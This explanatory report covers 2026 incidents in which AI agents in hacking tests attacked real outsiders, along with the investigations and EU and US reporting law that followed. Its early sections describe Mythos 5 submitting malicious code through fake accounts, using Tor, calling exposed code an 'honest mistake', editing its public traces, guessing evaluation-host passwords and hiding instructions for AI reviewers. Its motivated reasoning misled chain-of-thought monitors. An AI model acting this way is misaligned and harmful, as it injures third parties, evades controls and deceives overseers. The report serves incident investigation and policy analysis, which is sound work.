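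AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes a test comparing a new *cyber range* with an existing one. A cyber range is a simulated network in which an agent has to find a protected piece of data. AISI ran seven models 122 times in all, with open internet access and without the developers' *cyber classifiers*, the filters that normally block hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the Hugging Face break-in, took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

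In the worst run, Mythos 5 attempted a *supply-chain attack*, which plants malicious code in software that the intended victim is expected to install. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model first tried permitted methods, which failed. It then concluded that the target network obtained software from GitHub, a site where developers share code, and chose a project whose maintainer was not involved in the test. It submitted a malicious change and used fake accounts to press for approval. When a reviewer pointed out problems, it called them an "honest mistake", appeared to correct them and tried to add the malicious code again. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no resulting harm.

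### How AISI noticed the attack

Mythos 5 had used Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, to get round some of GitHub's restrictions. AISI's general security monitoring flagged the Tor traffic on the morning of 28 July. Staff soon found the malicious change and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But the misconduct had begun on 25 July, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked. If Mythos 5 had reached GitHub without using Tor, the attack might have lasted longer.

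AISI had its network alerts, the transcripts of all 122 runs and whatever the agents had left on GitHub. The public traces were the least reliable of these, because Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone challenged it. The transcripts also showed that one agent had left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and that agents in later runs found and used them. AISI then looked for older cases it might have missed. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that AISI scanned around 40,000 past transcripts.

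In August AISI attributed the incident partly to the agent's persistence and partly to AISI's own mistakes. In some runs, faulty instructions barred the agent from the network it needed. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack by the prohibited route in seven of its ten runs with such instructions. But agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions, so the error explains only part of what happened. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this had seemed unnecessary for models with alignment training. It also admitted that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models became more capable, although all its other evaluations already had finer network controls. An investigator would want the record of why this test lacked them.

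### Replaying the moment before the attack

The August report left open whether Mythos 5 knew that the maintainer was a real person. During the run, it had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas". AISI and Anthropic each published an investigation of this question on 23 October. They had shared transcripts and discussed their findings while they worked, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked separately.

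Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, set out AISI's investigation. They wanted to know whether better information would have stopped the attack, and they tested this with replays:

1. They took the transcript up to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious change.
2. They condensed the work so far into a summary. Agents on long tasks routinely do this when they run out of space, and then continue from the summary.
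3. They replaced misleading words such as "personas" and added up to 16 clarifications. These stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the internet connection was real.
4. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access, run by another AI model, supplied the replies from websites and tools.
5. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked it direct questions, such as whether the attack would harm a real person.

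They did 25 runs with no clarifications, 25 with two, and so on up to 16 clarifications. They counted a run as an attack if the model completed, attempted or prepared a harmful action against the maintainer.

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to answer that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but adding clarifications did not change how often it attacked. With all 16, it attacked in all 25 runs.

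If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it thought the maintainer was fictional, correcting that mistake should have stopped it. The belief therefore looks more like an excuse than a root cause. However, a model's answer to a question may differ from the assumption it works on during a task. In another experiment with all 16 clarifications, AISI asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn. As the attack went on, the model answered increasingly often that the maintainer was simulated, though nothing it had learned justified the change. An AI model reviewed the new evidence in the 25 runs and found that it counted against a link between the maintainer and the test in 18 of them and in favour in only one.

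An explicit prohibition made much more difference. When AISI added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, Mythos 5 attacked in only three of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The result gives some support to AISI's view in August that the missing instruction had contributed, although AISI tested the prohibition only in addition to the 16 clarifications.

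The replays also differed from the original in ways that could matter. Even with the clarifications, the summary listed the attack among the next steps, so the model received a plan and a warning about it in the same document. This contradiction might have confused the model, but confusion would be a better explanation if Mythos 5 had attacked in some of the runs with 16 clarifications and held back in others.

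### Testing other models

AISI also checked whether Mythos 5 was unusual. It tested eight models in 100 new simulated scenarios, each a hacking exercise with a stated target and notes on earlier failed attempts. The table shows the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason the model gave when it did not |
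|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
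| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's score of zero is less reassuring than it looks, because the model mostly gave up for practical reasons and might have scored differently on an easier target. Opus 4.8 ran out of space before finishing 153 of its 200 runs, so its measured rate may be too low.

Some of these models did much worse in replays of the original incident. Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 all frequently continued the attack in conditions where, if asked, they said it would harm real people. One reason is that the replays counted preparation as an attack, whereas the table counts only attempts at delivery. Another is probably that the replays began with an attack already under way. XenoSpectrum reported that, in the October findings, models attacked less if they recognised the harm early but almost never stopped once they had begun.

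An investigator who quotes a rate from a replay should therefore also give the starting point and the definition of an attack. Anthropic built its own simulation of an exercise with no permitted solution. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in it about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 each did so about 30% of the time. Both laboratories found Mythos 5 was the worst, but an outsider could not have predicted Anthropic's 30% from AISI's 1% and 0.3%.

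### What Anthropic could examine

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) analyses the worst transcript in depth and then the other eight in which Mythos 5 acted against outsiders. XenoSpectrum reports that in six of the eight, the model repeatedly tried to guess the password of the computer running the evaluation. In five, it expected an AI to review its code and tried to hide instructions for the reviewer. Anthropic judged the worst case about as serious as an earlier one in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software.

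AISI could have done most of this reading itself. A developer's real advantage is access to the inside of the model and to the records of its training. Anthropic had used both in a study in September of the PyPI case and three other incidents, which all took place in tests by another evaluation partner. As well as reading the chain of thought, it used these methods:

- It reran the models from chosen points in the transcripts with altered evidence, much as AISI did later.
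- It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of individual actions without the earlier context. They were much more likely to recognise a real system than the model had been during the incident.
- It examined the models' *activations*, the internal numbers that a model computes as it works. These weakly suggested that Mythos 5's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state.
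- It searched its production models and training data, going back to the Claude 4 series, for the origin of the biased reasoning.

The reruns also showed that a model's apparent good judgement in a single transcript may have been luck. An unreleased research model had broken into other companies' systems, then realised that they were real and stopped. When Anthropic reran the model from earlier points, it continued the attack most of the time.

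Anthropic searched the training records but did not find a definitive root cause. It found biased reasoning in transcripts from *reinforcement learning*, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. But this reasoning did not become more common during that stage, which suggests that the training did not directly encourage it.

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training may favour models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish a task, whether or not the evidence supports it. Anthropic's finding counts against the simplest version of this idea, in which the habit grows steadily with practice, but the model could still have acquired the habit at an earlier stage. AISI acknowledges that its evidence about training is indirect.

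A replay keeps the model fixed and changes its situation, so it can show that a missing instruction contributed to an attack. Testing a cause in training requires changing the training and comparing the resulting models. Anthropic did a little of this. It added more *alignment environments* (exercises meant to teach good conduct) to a model's reinforcement learning, and the model showed less biased reasoning in a separate test. That result suggests a remedy but does not explain where Mythos 5's habit came from.

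### Why newer models behaved better

AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they compared and that newer Claude models attacked less often. They also agree that Mythos 5 interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue, which AISI calls motivated reasoning and Anthropic mostly calls biased reasoning. According to XenoSpectrum, they disagree about why the newer models attacked less often. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised that they were being tested.

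A model that notices its surroundings are simulated may conclude that nobody can be hurt and attack more freely than it would in reality. If it notices that its conduct is being tested, it may instead behave better than usual. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tools' replies were fabricated. AISI left it out of the main replay results because its awareness of the simulation was too high for firm conclusions.

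The second kind of recognition, identifying an alignment test, is the problem with the newer Claude models. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2% of its runs across the 100 scenarios, but identified one 45% of the time when AISI asked it afterwards what the exercise was for. The newer Claude models were much more aware that they were in an alignment test. AISI read some of Opus 5.5's replays by hand and thought that this awareness might partly explain its perfect record.

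The disagreement is partly about emphasis. Anthropic also warned in September that its newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, and that it was unsure how far the results applied to the real world. Its evidence about alignment environments supports its explanation, but concerns biased reasoning in one test. A model that recognised that test could have done well for the same reason as Opus 5.5.

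A better experiment would compare two versions of one model that differ only in the alignment environments used in training. Anthropic could run both through the same scenarios, record how often each recognised a test, and compare how often they attacked in runs where neither did. If the version with the extra training still attacked less, the training would explain the difference. Since a model might recognise a test without writing that it had, Anthropic would also need to check the activations for signs of recognition. Only the developer can run this experiment unless it gives outsiders a great deal of access.

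Records of ordinary use would help check whether newer models do better in tests because they recognise them. Customers' agents sometimes get stuck on hard tasks when a harmful shortcut is available, and they have less reason to suspect a test. If newer models took such shortcuts less often in ordinary use than Mythos 5 and its contemporaries, test recognition would be a poor explanation for the improvement. Anthropic would have to find comparable cases among its customers' private records, and Mythos 5 was available only to invited organisations. AISI has also arranged for METR to review the transcripts independently, but they cover only the incident, so the review cannot establish why later models behave differently.

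### The chain of thought as evidence

AISI had access to the full chain of thought of every model it analysed, and considered this access crucial to understanding the incident. From the log of actions alone, the incident would have looked like a determined attack on a stranger, but in its written reasoning Mythos 5 kept describing the stranger as part of the exercise, which gave investigators a hypothesis to test.

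Accepting the hypothesis without the test would have been a mistake, and Anthropic had made the same kind of mistake in July. When it first disclosed three of its own incidents, it said that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation and admitted that it had relied too heavily on the model's own account of its beliefs. Anthropic had hurried to disclose the incidents, as a company in its position probably should. But a first report stays useful longer if it quotes the model's reasoning without treating that reasoning as the cause.

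Järviniemi and colleagues also checked the quality of the reasons. They asked each model whether the maintainer was real and listed 15 kinds of argument in the replies that they considered clearly invalid. The most common relied on a file in the project with instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant. Mythos 5 inferred from the file that the maintainer was an AI agent, but human programmers who use the assistant have the same file. In a circular argument, Mythos 5 reasoned that a responsible exercise would never direct agents at a stranger, so the maintainer could not be a stranger. It also cited dates in 2026 as a sign of a synthetic world, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026.

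Every invalid argument on the list supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. A model that was merely bad at judging evidence should have made some errors in the other direction. Mythos 5 also made more of these errors than less capable Claude models, so lack of ability does not explain them well. This is AISI's best evidence for motivated reasoning, although its staff drew up the list after reading the replies and another AI model counted the examples.

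Reasoning of this kind can mislead automated monitors too. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors, which read chains of thought after a run, would have caught its own incidents. They missed the PyPI case because they were misled by Mythos 5's reasoning that its environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. A separate Anthropic system that blocks actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably. Investigators who use an AI model to read transcripts, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI, run the same risk of the model being misled by the reasoning it reads.

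In AISI's replays, models reasoned explicitly about harm to real people or systems in 11% to 57% of their attacks, depending on the model. In the other attacks, the model may not have considered such harm, or may have considered it without writing that down, and the transcript cannot show which.

Many outsiders see only a summary of the reasoning, written by a second model. In AISI's replays with summaries, between 15% and 45% of the transcripts contained a refusal to continue, depending on the model tested. The original incident transcript also contained one. AISI thinks the model writing the summary introduced these refusals. A court that received only the summary might wrongly conclude that Mythos 5 had objected to the attack and then carried it out anyway. Developers should preserve the original reasoning for investigators, even if they show users a shorter version.

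Even the original can be incomplete because, as Anthropic points out, models do not always write down everything they are thinking. The unwritten part may be growing, since AISI reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

If a future Mythos model attacked a stranger without writing down why, investigators could still replay the attack, changing one fact at a time to see which changes stopped it, as AISI did. But they would have to guess which facts to change. Several of AISI's 16 clarifications answered arguments that Mythos 5 had given when questioned, and without those arguments the search would be slower and easier to get wrong. Investigators would also need the exact model that made the attack, so preserving old versions becomes more important as models' written reasoning becomes less useful.

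### What the system card had said

Anthropic published its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, about seven weeks before the incident. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz picks out a list of ways Mythos 5 fell short of human researchers, including circumventing safeguards, acting recklessly, skipping easy checks and failing to follow instructions. The most common fault was stating an unverified guess as fact. Mythos 5 did all of these things in AISI's test, most obviously when it guessed that the maintainer was part of the exercise.

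The list was easy to overlook, however, because it was in a part of the 319-page card on whether the model could speed up AI research. A reader worried about attacks on strangers had little reason to look there. The card rated the overall risk from misalignment as "very low", though higher than for models before Mythos Preview, an earlier release.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that previous system cards had described both motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. This is true. In one business simulation, for example, Fable 5 found reasons to take part in price-fixing, which it had earlier called unethical. But Anthropic concedes that the later incidents were more serious than anything it had reported in the cards.

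A careful reader in June could have predicted that Mythos 5 would sometimes ignore limits on a difficult task and make excuses for doing so. That prediction would have justified restricting its internet access during a hacking test. The reader could not have predicted fake identities, pressure on a human reviewer or repeated attempts after somebody had exposed the code, and had no rate for estimating how often such things would happen. AISI, which specialises in testing these models, did not anticipate them either.

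Anthropic could not have filled this gap by disclosing more, because it did not have the information. It says its pre-release audits showed no sign of misalignment this severe, and that it had never tested with a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It has since added such an exercise to its pre-release tests. A future card could report how often a model attacks outsiders in that exercise, which would be much more informative alongside how often the model suspected it was being tested.

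## What European and American law makes developers write, keep and hand over

OpenAI invited an outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic chose to publish its own study of Mythos 5. Both companies also had legal duties when their agents attacked outsiders in July 2026. The EU's rules for developers of general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, and California's law on advanced models since January 2026. But lawmakers wrote both sets of rules mainly with released models in mind, and about 95% of the agents in the break-in ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to release.

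### What the EU makes developers write in advance

The EU's AI Act defines a *general-purpose AI model* as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, like the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Act places stricter duties on models with *systemic risk*, roughly the most capable ones, because their failures could do damage across the EU. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

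The European Commission's *Article 53* requires developers of general-purpose models to keep a technical file that authorities can request, give information to companies that build products on the model, and publish a summary of the training material. Developers who release a model openly need only publish the summary, unless the model has systemic risk.

The technical file and the information for product makers both cover the model's tasks, usage policy, release date, licence, size and data sources. Only the technical file must describe how the developer built the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI*, a copy of the Act's list for the file, includes the training methods, the reasons for key design choices and what the model "is designed to optimise for". For models with systemic risk, the list also includes test results, adversarial testing, alignment training and a description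 of how the software components fit together. The Commission's *Annex XII*, the list for product makers, adds practical details such as the maximum length of an input.

The Act entitles a software firm building a pharmacy chatbot to "a good understanding" of the model's general limits, but these rules give the firm no right to the developer's full results on medical questions.

The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with these duties, comes with the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*. Tick boxes on the form show which information goes to the AI Office (which enforces these rules for the Commission), to national authorities, and to companies that build on the model.

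| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended uses and usage policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | To two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Computing power used in training | To two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Types, sources and processing of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Checks for bias in the data | Yes | Yes | No |
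| Training process, and reasons for design choices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Proof of the model's identity, such as a digital fingerprint of its files | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hardware and software needed to use the model | No | No | Yes |

Developers give product makers their items without being asked, but give the authorities theirs only if the AI Office requests them, states its purpose and asks for no more than is strictly necessary.

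Some of these entries could help explain a fault that came from training. For example, the user ratings that OpenAI added to GPT-4o's training in April 2025 would have belonged in the description of what the model was designed to optimise for. But the form recommends about 400 words for the whole training process and 200 for the reasons behind it, so an answer might mention the ratings without giving their weight.

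The form would have been less useful after the break-in. It lists the names of a model's publicly available versions, so OpenAI's research prototype would not appear, and it has no field for what a model did on a particular day. The public summary is narrower still, with no test results or incidents. According to the Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the summary's purposes include helping copyright holders find out whether developers used their work.

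### Model Reports

Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Code explains how. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, while Meta has not, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. A company that doesn't sign has to show the Commission that it complies in another adequate way.

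Signatories promise to give the AI Office a *Model Report* by the time they put a model on the EU market. It resembles a system card, but the AI Office gets it without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists the report's contents, including the developer's estimates of each systemic risk, all relevant test results and how the developer scored them, the safeguards and their limitations, any available reports by outside evaluators, and the developer's plans for the model over the next six months.

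Model Reports also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If a system card reports that a model behaved badly in 1% of runs, readers have to trust the developer's definition of bad behaviour. The AI Office can use the samples to check some of the scoring itself. Five samples are much more likely to reveal common faults than rare ones. In the UK government's test, Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in 9 of its 43 runs, so five random samples would have had about a 70% chance of including at least one of those runs. For a fault that appears in 1% of runs, the chance is about 5%. The developer must also include any run that is important for understanding a risk, and the AI Office can ask for a larger sample.

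Signatories must update the report if something seriously undermines their case that the model's risks are acceptable, such as an incident or near miss, even one involving a similar model from another company. Each update includes a changelog that explains how and why the report changed. The changelog is a record of changes to the report, but if a deliberate change to the model triggers an update, the developer must complete the update before releasing that change.

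The most useful requirement for an investigator may be a brief one near the end of the chapter, which obliges signatories to keep track of the "key decisions" they make in assessing and reducing systemic risk and to show them to the AI Office on request. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff advised letting a suspicious test continue, which was arguably such a decision. The outside investigators' agreement with OpenAI did not cover that advice.

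### Incident reports and their deadlines

The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Code sets deadlines for these reports, which start when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved.

| What the model contributed to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
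| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or theft of the model | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The first report covers the dates, the harm and victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement and the response. The developer updates this report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then sends a final report within 60 days. The final report must include a root cause analysis, with the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs, and any failure of the safeguards. The Commission has published a template for these reports, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

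OpenAI found Hugging Face's credentials among its agents' files on 20 July, so under the Code its first report was due by 25 July. If it filed that day, its first update was due by 22 August, four days before it published its technical report.

Splitting the report this way is sensible because nobody could have written a reliable root cause analysis on 25 July. The outside investigators had not yet arrived, and they would later revise what both companies had said about the agents' motive. The final report would cover what happened, why the model behaved as it did and why the safeguards failed. It would only partly cover what the developer knew beforehand, because the Code's requirements include earlier patterns and near misses but not internal warnings as such.

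The attack by Mythos 5 on a software maintainer is harder to classify. The maintainer refused the malicious code and AISI found no resulting harm, so the attack looks like what the Code calls a near miss, an event that might have become a serious incident but did not. In this case, the maintainer's careful reading of the code prevented one. A near miss can trigger an update to the Model Report, but it has no deadline of its own.

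Deadlines that start only when a developer learns of an incident also give it little reason to look hard for incidents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The Code partly addresses this problem by requiring signatories to check sources such as press reports, social media and incident databases.

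Signatories must keep the information they gather about a serious incident for at least five years, and documentation of things such as the model's architecture and test results for at least ten years after release. The drafters acknowledged that information can be lost or overwritten before a developer notices an incident, and called for developers to keep records in advance. But the Code does not specify which event logs to keep or for how long. If Anthropic had deleted its logs after 30 days, it would have lost the record of the Philadelphia tip weeks before anyone looked for it.

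### Did OpenAI have to report the break-in?

OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the break-in, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Lawyers disagree about whether the company had to notify them.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", and that lawmakers had never envisaged agents escaping from tests (reported in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). The Act's definition of a general-purpose model supports him. It excludes models that developers use for research or prototyping before putting them on the market, and OpenAI's prototype fits that description closely.

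But *Article 55* of the Act requires developers to assess risks that may stem from "the development" of models with systemic risk, as well as from their sale and use. The Code likewise covers a model's whole life, including the period before release. It is hard to see how a developer could assess the risks of development while treating all of development as exempt.

Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, take a position between these two, arguing that the break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. About 5% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market. If all of them had run on the prototype, the case for a duty to report would have been weaker, though the harm to Hugging Face would have been the same.

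Which harms count as serious incidents is also open to argument. The Act's definition covers death and serious harm to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment, but it does not mention cyberattacks by name. The Code does, so by signing it OpenAI took on a clearer commitment than it had under the Act alone.

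A Commission official told Euronews that the Commission won't enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act applies once an escaped model affects the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU, so on this view the Act covers the break-in. This approach has a weakness, because it makes a developer's duties depend on where its agents go. Failing to contain the agents would have been just as serious if they had attacked a company with no European business. The precautions that might have prevented either attack also have to be in place before a model escapes.

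### What the AI Office can demand

Until 2 August 2026 the AI Office had to rely on developers to cooperate. The Next Web reported that Anthropic agreed in June to share its Mythos model, months after the EU first asked for it. Since that date in August, the Commission has been able to compel answers.

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission ask a developer for the documents the Act requires and for "any additional information" it needs to judge whether the developer has complied. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate a model itself if that information is not enough, or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It may appoint independent experts and ask for access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code.

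These powers cover much of what METR wanted at OpenAI. An expert with access to the exact model could attempt a replay, and "additional information" could include transcripts, training records and the alerts from May and June. But neither article mentions interviewing staff or visiting a company's premises. The Commission would also face the same legal dispute if it asked to run the prototype, since OpenAI could argue that the prototype is not a general-purpose model under the Act.

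Penalties for breaking the rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A company can also be liable for refusing a request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation. That could matter in a case like Cruise's, where it was easier to punish the company for its false account than for the crash.

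According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Citing that report, Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

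The AI Office's judgement is informative because OpenAI's disclosures were unusually full for the industry. A technical report and an outside investigation were already public, but the regulator still wanted more information. It asked not only about the course of the attack but also about how the companies contain and monitor their models, which the outside investigators had mostly left to OpenAI.

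In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The case would then focus on what the companies should have anticipated rather than what the agents did outside the test, and investigators could establish that from documents written before the incident.

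### High-risk systems

The AI Act has separate rules for *high-risk systems*, such as software that screens job applicants or helps to control machinery. These rules are closer to what an accident investigator needs. The systems must record events automatically, and companies must normally keep the logs they control for at least six months. If a serious incident occurs, the provider must investigate it and report it to a national authority, generally within 15 days. The provider must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes.

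The European Commission (2025) explained in draft guidance on incident reports that these duties are separate from those for general-purpose models. Amendments adopted in 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even once these rules apply, an agent in a hacking test will not count as a high-risk system merely because it is dangerous. The EU's most specific rules on logs therefore did not require anyone to preserve the evidence of either July incident.

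### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a transparency report when they release a new model, and may include it in a system card. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their general approach to catastrophic risks, summarise their assessments of each new model, and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved.

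In California, developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The reports are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law, but from 2027 the office will publish an anonymised annual summary.

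GovAI reports that California officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting. They could have based that conclusion on the law's list of four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | The Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, causing death or injury | No reported death or injury |
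| Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident | No reported harm on this scale |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or injury | Loss of control, but no reported injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Debatable |

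Only the last category is difficult. The agents evaded controls, and some altered parts of their own transcripts. The test was meant to measure hacking rather than deception, so the exception for tests might not apply. The agents' conduct would still have to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer judges that first, and California would normally learn of the evidence only if the developer decided to report it.

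Large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, normally every three months. This requirement covers some models that are never released. But the summaries describe expected risks, so they are a poor substitute for an incident report when an agent has already escaped its containment.

New York's RAISE Act follows SB 53 in many respects but sets a shorter deadline for reporting safety incidents. From 1 January 2027, large developers must report them to the state within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. The shorter deadline preserves more evidence, but only for incidents that meet the reporting threshold.

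### Why the FTC wants marketing material

The federal government began with consumer law. On 14 October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena, each more than 50 pages long. *FTC subpoenas OpenAI, Anthropic over consumer harms* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency requested documents on security incidents and safeguards as well as marketing material and privacy policies. The agency also plans to make senior executives testify.

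The request for marketing material makes sense because the FTC has no general power to regulate AI safety but can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. To prove deception, it needs to know both what a company told people and what the company knew. Suppose a developer advertises that its agents cannot leave their sandbox, while its internal reports describe three escapes in the previous month. The reports alone would show a safety problem, but together with the advertisement they could show that the company misled its customers.

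Under this approach, system cards could be used as evidence against the companies that publish them, since a card contains many dated statements about safeguards. The approach also narrows the inquiry, because a company that made no promises about its tests would be harder to accuse of deception, however careless the tests were. The FTC could argue instead that the conduct was unfair, but it would then have to show substantial injury to consumers, and the main victim of the July break-in was a company.

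The demands go further than the orders the FTC sent to seven chatbot companies in 2025 for a study of the industry, because they are meant to gather evidence for possible litigation. Testimony from executives could help establish who knew about the earlier escapes and who decided to continue, which the EU's written requests might not reveal.

### What federal agencies recommend preserving

Also in October, a White House task force told AI developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm. It acted after Anthropic revealed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website when it was supposed to fill in a practice form. Shortly afterwards, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for incidents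 in the training and testing of AI agents.

The practices define a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer, but not if its primary cause is an attacker directing the agent, for example through prompt injection. The agencies also want reports of near misses.

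By this definition, OpenAI would probably have had an incident to report in May 2026, when staff saw an agent reaching the internet without permission. It is less clear whether the attack by Mythos 5 would count. AISI had given the agents open internet access and had not told them to leave outsiders alone, so someone could argue that the attack broke no explicit rule of the test. If that argument were accepted, an operator who set few limits would have fewer incidents to report. The agencies could avoid this by treating any unsanctioned attack on an outsider as a control incident, whatever instructions the agent had been given.

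Hoefer summarises what the agencies ask developers to do after a control incident:

- preserve the evidence and reconstruct what the agents did
- keep logs that are resistant to tampering
- analyse the root causes and write an after-action report
- strengthen controls before restarting the system

Tamper-resistant logs make it harder for agents to edit their own records. Following the practices would also have required OpenAI to investigate more thoroughly in July before it resumed testing. The company repaired a server that agents had taken over and restarted after two days, when its leaders still did not understand how the agents were communicating. But the practices are voluntary, and a company under pressure to finish a test may find reasons to restart.

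### Secrecy and public scrutiny

Most of these reports go only to officials. The AI Office must protect trade secrets in what it receives. Signatories of the Code have to publish only summaries of their Model Reports, and only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove anything that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information. California also keeps incident reports confidential.

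There are good reasons to keep such reports confidential. A full account of how agents escaped from a sandbox could help someone else's agents do the same, and transcripts may contain stolen passwords or private data. Confidentiality may also make companies more candid. As Hoefer points out, a report that sets out what failed and what engineers knew at the time is valuable to plaintiffs and prosecutors as well as to safety researchers.

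The disadvantage of confidential reports is that very few people can check them. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter urged the Commission in 2025 to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff and to hire more of the best technical talent.

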